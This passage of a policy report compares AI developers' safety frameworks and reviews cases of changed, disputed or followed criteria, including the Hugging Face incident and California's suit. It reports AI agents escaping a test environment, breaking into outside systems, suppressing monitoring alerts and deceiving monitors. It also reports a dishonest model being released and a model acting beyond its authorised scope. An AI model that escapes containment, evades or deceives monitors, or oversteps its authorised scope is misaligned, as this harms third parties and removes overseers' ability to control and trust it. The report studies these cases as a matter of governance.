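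Companies did much better at describing how they reach a decision, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent. But the chief executive or other senior managers usually make the final decision. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership can decide without it, and a board committee can reverse the leadership's decision. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver clearly gave their boards such a role. Companies often disclose who approves a release, but seldom who could block one against the chief executive's wishes.

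xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and both lost marks. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. Google DeepMind had one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example. The new version removed the figure and referred only to "historical rates". Neither company explained these changes clearly, so readers could not tell a correction from a retreat. A scoring method that stays the same over time is useful here, because it picks up small changes of wording that few people would notice by reading the latest version.

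On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that had help from SaferAI in writing its framework, scored highest on outside audits and came third overall. Stelling and colleagues offer two explanations. The leaders may have something to learn from smaller companies, or companies further from the frontier may promise more because they are less likely to have to act on it. The second explanation is a reason to be wary of high scores. It fits the theory of cheap talk, since a company gives up nothing by setting a strict threshold that none of its models will reach.

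### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, before the first safety frameworks, seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect the model weights and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Nobody monitored compliance, and a company that broke a commitment faced no penalty. The commitments are therefore one of the few large cases in AI of public promises without enforcement.

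*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications for evidence on each. The sixteen companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13, although Apple had joined only five months before the search period ended. The average for securing model weights was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

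A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, so it doesn't show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company could have guarded its model weights well without saying so, perhaps because a full account of its defences against insiders could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

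A company could earn a point fairly easily on other indicators, such as whether it "empowers" its trust and safety teams or supports initiatives that help citizens understand AI. A point also does not show that the promise changed anything, since companies may already have been doing what they promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to separate new conduct from old. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, but they include some of the largest companies, which also publish the most.

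The promises were also narrow in scope. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it did not apply to a signatory's next model if that model lagged behind GPT-4.

The evidence stops at the end of 2024, before most companies had published a safety framework. The 53 per cent average therefore describes an early period of voluntary promises and is a poor guide to what the same companies publish now.

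### How much depends on the rater

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more heavily on expert opinion. Seven reviewers gave each of nine companies a letter grade in six areas, based on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and organised under 37 indicators. They could weight the evidence as they liked, and the institute publishes only the averages. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

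One of the six areas is safety frameworks, so these grades can be set beside SaferAI's scores for the same developers.

| Company | SaferAI: all criteria | SaferAI: risk analysis and evaluation only | Index: grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D |

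Anthropic leads in two columns, where xAI has the worst result, but the two companies tie in the column closest to decision criteria. Anthropic's high overall score comes mostly from governance and safeguards. Some of the differences between SaferAI and the index may also arise because several companies revised their frameworks in the eight months between the two cut-off dates.

Other raters disagree more sharply. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues say they counted only explicit commitments in the frameworks, and Meta's framework describes attack scenarios in unusual detail. Other scorecards also count research and reports on individual models.

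Experts may also credit a company for something other than its documents. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both received a D- for safety frameworks, although the Future of Life Institute notes that neither has published one and that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. DeepSeek, another Chinese company without a framework, received an F.

Four of the eight companies graded in both December 2025 and July 2026 had a lower overall grade the second time, and one had a higher grade. The companies may have become less careful, or the reviewers may have expected more from them as their models grew more capable. The averages don't show which. The institute says it wants the index to create reputational pressure, and one reviewer heads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Both facts are reasons not to read much into a small change, though neither makes the grades wrong.

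SaferAI's scores are easier to dispute because the researchers published their reasoning for every mark, in more than 100,000 words. Their totals aren't exact either. An earlier version of the study put Anthropic at 35 per cent and the composite at 52. Revisions to one study can move a result by a point or two, so Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind means very little.

Counting how many policies contain a given element requires much less of this judgement but doesn't measure how strong the element is. In 2025, METR catalogued the common elements of twelve published policies. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). These counts are compatible with SaferAI's finding that no company scored above half marks on stopping development, because a weak condition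 still counts.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, mostly measures how much companies disclose about their models' training data, computing power and use, rather than how they decide whether to release them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the 2025 edition, though the researchers had also changed the indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95 but is not among the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI scored, so a company can be very open about its models and still tell readers little about what would stop it from releasing one.

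### Thresholds in a common unit

Anterola and colleagues compared what three leading companies say about cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. So a model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had deferred setting a cyber threshold in an earlier policy and dropped the category from its February 2026 version. Companies often check for these thresholds with private tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

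As a remedy, Anterola and colleagues propose expressing every misuse threshold as expected harm. For each type of attack, this is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance of success and the average damage per success. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed and each success causes $5 million in damage. The expected harm is $100 million. If a new model raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4 per cent, expected harm would rise by $200 million to $300 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the company releases the model. If limiting access to vetted customers cut exposure to a quarter, the added harm would be $50 million. An industry-wide limit of $100 million in added harm would therefore forbid the public release but allow the restricted one.

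This would let outsiders compare companies, but disagreements would then be about the estimates rather than the wording. If the developer assumed that the success rate would rise only to 2.5 per cent, the added harm from a public release would be $87.5 million, and the model would pass. An auditor would have to check that assumption, and the data are poor. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe many of their other inputs as illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose any figure for biological weapons.

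### Whether the law made criteria more precise

Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* saw some of the first documents published under California's law. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but says these have "weak teeth". Some still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides, so the added detail has not clearly made them firmer. The law may not be the only reason companies wrote more, since more capable models also give them more risks to write about.

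Two companies have responded to the law by writing a second document. Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 in addition to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that its older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the new framework as voluntary and designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In the framework, OpenAI mentions "various frontier AI laws" but names only California's and the EU's. OpenAI also designates it as the company's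 official framework under SB 53, so California law requires the company to follow it.

This split between the two documents could weaken the adherence duty. OpenAI can now argue that the *Preparedness Framework* is a separate, voluntary policy and that breaking it does not breach SB 53. The attorney general could reply that OpenAI says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". No court has settled the question, and until one does, a company has a reason to leave its firmest promises out of the document it is legally required to follow.

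OpenAI's new framework, a legal document, contains real thresholds. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the "Critical" level of the older *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word. But the *Preparedness Framework* also sets out when each level requires safeguards, while the new framework describes the tiers without specifying which safeguards each one requires.

One innocent explanation is that the document also serves as the public summary of a fuller framework for EU purposes, so European officials may have details that the public lacks. Still, the law does not seem to have led either company to publish more precise criteria, and the pattern fits the prediction that legal liability makes companies cautious about what they promise. A proper test would score each company's legal document on SaferAI's 65 criteria and compare the result with the score for its voluntary policy.

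### Testing one criterion

The central rule in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is that if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". Suppose OpenAI releases a model, and an outside security firm then shows that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in five well-defended systems without human help. The firm wants to know whether OpenAI has broken its rule.

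The firm would first try to show that the model belongs in the top tier, which requires such exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI does not define "many". It also leaves the decision to a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", most of which the firm has not seen. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is a sensible practice, but OpenAI does not promise to follow it every time.

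Even if OpenAI agreed about the tier, the firm would not have found a breach. The rule allows the release of a top-tier model unless its remaining risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI gives no acceptable level for any tier. The firm might add that it got past the safeguards in 12 of 500 attempts, but OpenAI could answer that its monitoring catches such cases soon enough, and the framework contains no figure to contradict that.

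OpenAI would therefore break this rule only if it judged the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. The evidence for that would be in its internal records. The company promises to document why it considers each model's risk acceptable. California's attorney general or an Illinois auditor could ask for that document, but a journalist could not get it without a leak. Outsiders can more easily check some lesser promises, such as publishing material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

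OpenAI's voluntary rule from 2023 was easier to test, because an outsider needed only the model's risk score. A testable version of the 2026 rule might forbid public access to a top-tier model until a named outside tester had tried 500 times to get past its safeguards and succeeded fewer than five times. If the model were released after 12 successes, anyone with the tester's report could see the breach. The rule would score well under SaferAI's method because it is precise. It would score just as well if 500 attempts were far too few to reveal what a determined attacker could do, because the method checks whether a company has set a standard, not whether the standard is high enough.

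## Cases of changed, disputed and followed criteria at AI developers

Seven cases from 2024 to 2026 give some idea of what developers do when a criterion could delay or prevent a launch. In each case, outsiders can compare a published criterion or assurance with a decision, but they usually can't see the records behind the decision.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version that no longer contains a general promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. One level of safeguards, ASL-3, included security against model theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed this security,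 Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The stricter safeguards are among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

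- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. Under the new policy, the developer in the running example could go ahead even though safeguard Y is untested and a competitor is about to launch. It would have to publish a report explaining its view of the risks. If the comparison with rivals played a major part in the decision, the developer's board and the trust that oversees the board would have to approve that report.

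Even under the old policy, Anthropic could avoid pausing by substituting interim measures for the full safeguards or by invoking its exception for cases where rivals lacked equivalent protection. It had also put ASL-3 in place by May 2025 and had barely defined the levels above it, so it mainly gave up a promise about safeguards that did not exist yet. But the old policy made pausing the default, with an exception for rivals' recklessness, whereas the new one normally allows Anthropic to proceed.

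Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it hoped, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic added that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

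The announcement also contains some evidence that the old criteria had changed Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic says it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because it needed them to comply with the criteria. The company has an interest in praising its own policy, but the claim is at least specific, and Anthropic did activate the safeguards.

Gallagher gives a harsher account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these policies. She quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Gallagher concludes from the episode that a company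 will discard its own rules when they become too burdensome.

Karnofsky's remark points to a drawback of firm criteria that a reader of the policy would not see. If crossing a threshold is very burdensome for the developer, testers have a reason to find that the model has not crossed it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models of this strength. That was a careful response to doubt, but outsiders cannot tell whether the incentive affected the finding.

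The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) assesses the change more favourably in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomes the new reports, though it notes that they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. It worries most that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

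The rewrite had no legal consequence, since the policy is voluntary and Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with SB 53. The change fits the prediction that a developer will amend a rule rather than break it, although Anthropic wrote that the race it feared had not yet arisen. The company published the new version on the day it took effect, so critics could not object beforehand. Their later comments led to a small clarification in April, when Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In September it used that freedom to delay its next model by at least six weeks. A developer can therefore show restraint without a criterion that requires it, but if Anthropic had carried on, outsiders would have had no broken criterion to complain about.

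### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, which it had not done for any earlier launch.

OpenAI based this decision on three kinds of test: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on flawed web applications, and longer attacks on a simulated network. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of them. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in that category, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out the possibility.

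The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before such a release, as Fortune (2026) noted, and OpenAI had introduced some against people misusing the model. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by launching the model without safeguards to stop the model itself from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply. The company argued that its framework required these safeguards only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified its intention in the safety report.

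Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That criticism holds whichever reading of the rule is correct. OpenAI itself said the framework did not settle the matter, and it published the clarification together with the model. A developer that interprets its rules at launch can nearly always find an interpretation that permits the launch.

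OpenAI also handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not show that the model had dangerous hacking skills, but assumed that it did. It could not properly measure long-range autonomy either, but concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts that the model lacked the ability. Assuming dangerous hacking skills activated safeguards that OpenAI already had, whereas assuming long-range autonomy would have required others. There may be a technical reason for the difference, such as clearer results on the autonomy tests, but a published rule for doubtful cases would have shown whether OpenAI was applying the same standard to both.

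Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a rule for unintentionally ambiguous wording, though not a very demanding one. The company followed the judgement of its chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy, then tried to clarify the wording in the next version. This rule would have settled the OpenAI dispute quickly, but in favour of those who wanted to launch.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Since May, OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 has been its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its older framework. Nolan described the older framework's commitments as legally binding in February, but by July called that framework voluntary in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026). Anyone repeating the Midas Project's complaint now would have a weaker legal argument.

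### Smaller departures at xAI, Google and Anthropic

xAI set the most precise criterion in any of these cases. According to Gallagher, the company published a framework in August 2025 that ruled out deploying a model if it lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI nonetheless released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it carries out tasks by itself than when it chats.

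SB 53 was not yet in force, so this was a nearly pure case of publication without enforcement. As theory predicts, the precise threshold let anyone with the score see the conflict. This did not stop xAI from releasing the model, which suggests that it expected to lose little from the criticism. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just under the threshold. The threshold may have led xAI to improve that model or to keep testing until it passed, or the result may be a coincidence.

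Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. Google had committed to running new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Its score on a difficult reasoning test rose to 84.6 per cent, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google answered that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had run further tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

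A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model all along. This is plausible but unproven, and Google may well have done all the testing it promised. The public could not check, because Google published no new evaluation when it launched the update.

When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It disclosed these departures from the policy without having been accused of them, and judged that they posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced its staff to rush. The explanation is reasonable, and the disclosure is close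 to what a comply-or-explain rule would require. But Anthropic also loosened its rule, and no outsider had to agree that this was the right remedy.

### The Hugging Face incident and SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state officials found the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The act generally counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and there were no reports of either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said that Governor Newsom should have signed his broader bill in 2024.

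The act separately requires developers to follow their own frameworks, whether or not anybody is harmed, and the reporting threshold does not affect that duty. To enforce it, however, the attorney general would need to identify a rule that OpenAI had broken. The central rule in OpenAI's official framework depends on whether the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, so a loss of control does not by itself prove a breach. That may help explain why California turned to much older laws.

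### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

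Neither claim is brought under SB 53, and press accounts of the complaint do not mention the act. The state could still invoke the act indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice.

The older law also offers remedies that SB 53 lacks. The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The civil penalties are small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents that Bonta alleges as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to every consumer as a violation.

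OpenAI's public statements matter most to the claim of deception. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), contrasts OpenAI's safety promises with models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". California courts ask whether a statement is likely to deceive the public, so the state would not have to prove that OpenAI meant to mislead.

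In 2002 the California Supreme Court allowed a private claim under the same law against Nike over its public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was taking part in a political debate, but the court treated its statements as commercial speech. The case settled before trial. OpenAI might likewise argue that its statements about safety contribute to a public debate rather than describe a product.

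A published criterion is harder to use in this way than an assurance. Evidence can contradict an assurance such as "We test under constant oversight" because it is a claim about present facts. A criterion such as "We will pause if the risk is unacceptable" is a promise about the future, and it deceives people only if the company never meant to keep it or still displays it after abandoning it. Vague wording also protects a company, much as it does under SB 53. But consumer law covers voluntary statements, so few American developers publish with no legal risk.

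OpenAI's own disclosures also supplied part of the case against it. The figure of 80 comes from what the company told the attorney general's office about occasions when it lost control of agents, and IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI had promised in September to disclose incidents even when their significance was uncertain. If such disclosures lead to lawsuits, other developers may decide to look less closely for incidents or report fewer of them. The state responds that OpenAI was not candid enough. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports a complaint from Bonta's office that the company has not answered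 detailed questions about the incidents.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and said the company would continue to work with the attorney general. If other developers have the same problem, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but its assurances could still have been misleading.

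No court has ruled on these allegations. The Florida Attorney General's Office had already brought a similar argument against OpenAI over a different kind of harm. Its complaint accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Like California's, it combines claims of deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. If either state wins, developers will have a reason to check every safety statement on their websites, including those in voluntary frameworks.

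### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is the best candidate for a published criterion that worked. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

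Outsiders invoked this criterion before OpenAI did. On 25 July, Nolan reported that several experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face incident had already met it. When Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this, the company did not answer and referred to a review in progress. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the criterion on a plain reading, but he acknowledged some room for argument. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack qualified.

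Two weeks later OpenAI changed its position, at least for its next model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further pauses in training, the last ending on 28 August. On 1 September the company named Astra its first Critical model and limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later it began a wider release of a version that refused advanced hacking requests.

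This sequence is consistent with the framework. OpenAI had promised only to stop work on a Critical model until it had set suitable standards, not to withhold the model, and it did stop some of its work. But OpenAI also decided what those standards were and whether it had met them. It later admitted that agents could suppress monitoring alerts, which raises doubts about its internal controls but does not establish that Astra was involved or that the company had broken its rule.

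Other pressures could have produced the same decisions. On 4 August, three days before OpenAI's announcement, a group of state attorneys general, including Iowa's, criticised the company in a letter for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The group also demanded more openness (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September, Bonta told TheWrap that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Hugging Face incident was also in the news for weeks, and a second attack by a newly released model would have been a commercial disaster.

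The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to outside pressure, since it did not publicly mention the Critical rating until after the incident, the experts' criticism and the letter. But the published criterion also seems to have mattered, because OpenAI used the category it had defined, and it stopped work and tightened controls roughly as the framework described. It had also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, before any comparable scandal, so it seems to use its categories even when nobody is forcing it to. The incident probably made restraint necessary, and the framework influenced what kind of restraint OpenAI chose. The published wording also let Calvin ask a specific question that he could not have asked about a secret policy.

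The evidence is weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said in late September that OpenAI had abandoned a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's cyber thresholds measure what a model can do, not whether it obeys instructions, so they did not clearly require this decision. The broader rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk could cover it, but could equally have permitted a release with extra monitoring. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers have little use for an agent that goes beyond its instructions. The decision may have been entirely responsible, but it is little evidence that published criteria bind developers.

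### What seven cases can support

| Case | Legal force of the criterion | Who noticed | Developer's account | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late and incomplete tests (2024) | Voluntary | Anthropic | Minor lapses; the short interval led to rushed tests | Disclosure and a longer interval |
| xAI, honesty threshold (August 2025) | Voluntary | Midas Project | The threshold did not apply to a coding model | Criticism |
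| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Allegedly binding under SB 53 | Midas Project | The rule was ambiguous and required autonomy as well | No announced enforcement |
| Google, Deep Think update (February 2026) | Disputed whether a new evaluation was due | Midas Project | Existing evaluations applied, with some further tests | Criticism |
| Anthropic, promise to pause (February 2026) | Voluntary | Anthropic announced it | One company cannot meet the strictest standards alone | Criticism and a small clarification |
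| OpenAI, assurances about testing (2026) | General consumer and nuisance law | State attorney general | Every major laboratory has the same problem | Lawsuit, undecided |
| OpenAI, Astra models (August and September 2026) | Voluntary, alongside an official framework | Outside experts, then OpenAI | It could not rule out Critical capability | Pauses, restricted access and a shelved release |

The cases show that a developer can release a model that exceeds a numerical limit the developer set for itself and face little more than criticism. A developer can also publicly rewrite its most important promise, and a state can use a developer's public assurances against it in court. One example is enough to show that each of these can happen, but the xAI example rests on a single critical source.

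These cases cannot show how often developers follow their criteria, because outsiders are much more likely to hear about a breach than about a compliant decision. Suppose developers made 100 important decisions and followed their criteria in 90 of them. If outsiders learned of half the breaches but only one in twenty of the compliant decisions, they would know of five breaches and four or five compliant decisions. They might conclude that developers break their criteria about half the time, when the true figure was one in ten.

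The list could instead undercount breaches, because a company can easily publicise a delayed launch and keep a skipped test to itself, and breaches during internal use may never come out. The Midas Project identified three of the seven cases, so the list also reflects what one small group chose to watch. Its staff can compare a public score with a public threshold, but they have no access to the meetings in which a company decides not to pause.

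A developer's motive is hard to establish even in the best-documented cases. To show that a criterion caused a decision, an investigator would want the draft launch plans, the test results and the record of who argued for what, and ideally the same records for a similar decision at a company without such a criterion. California's suit may make some of these documents public if it reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence.
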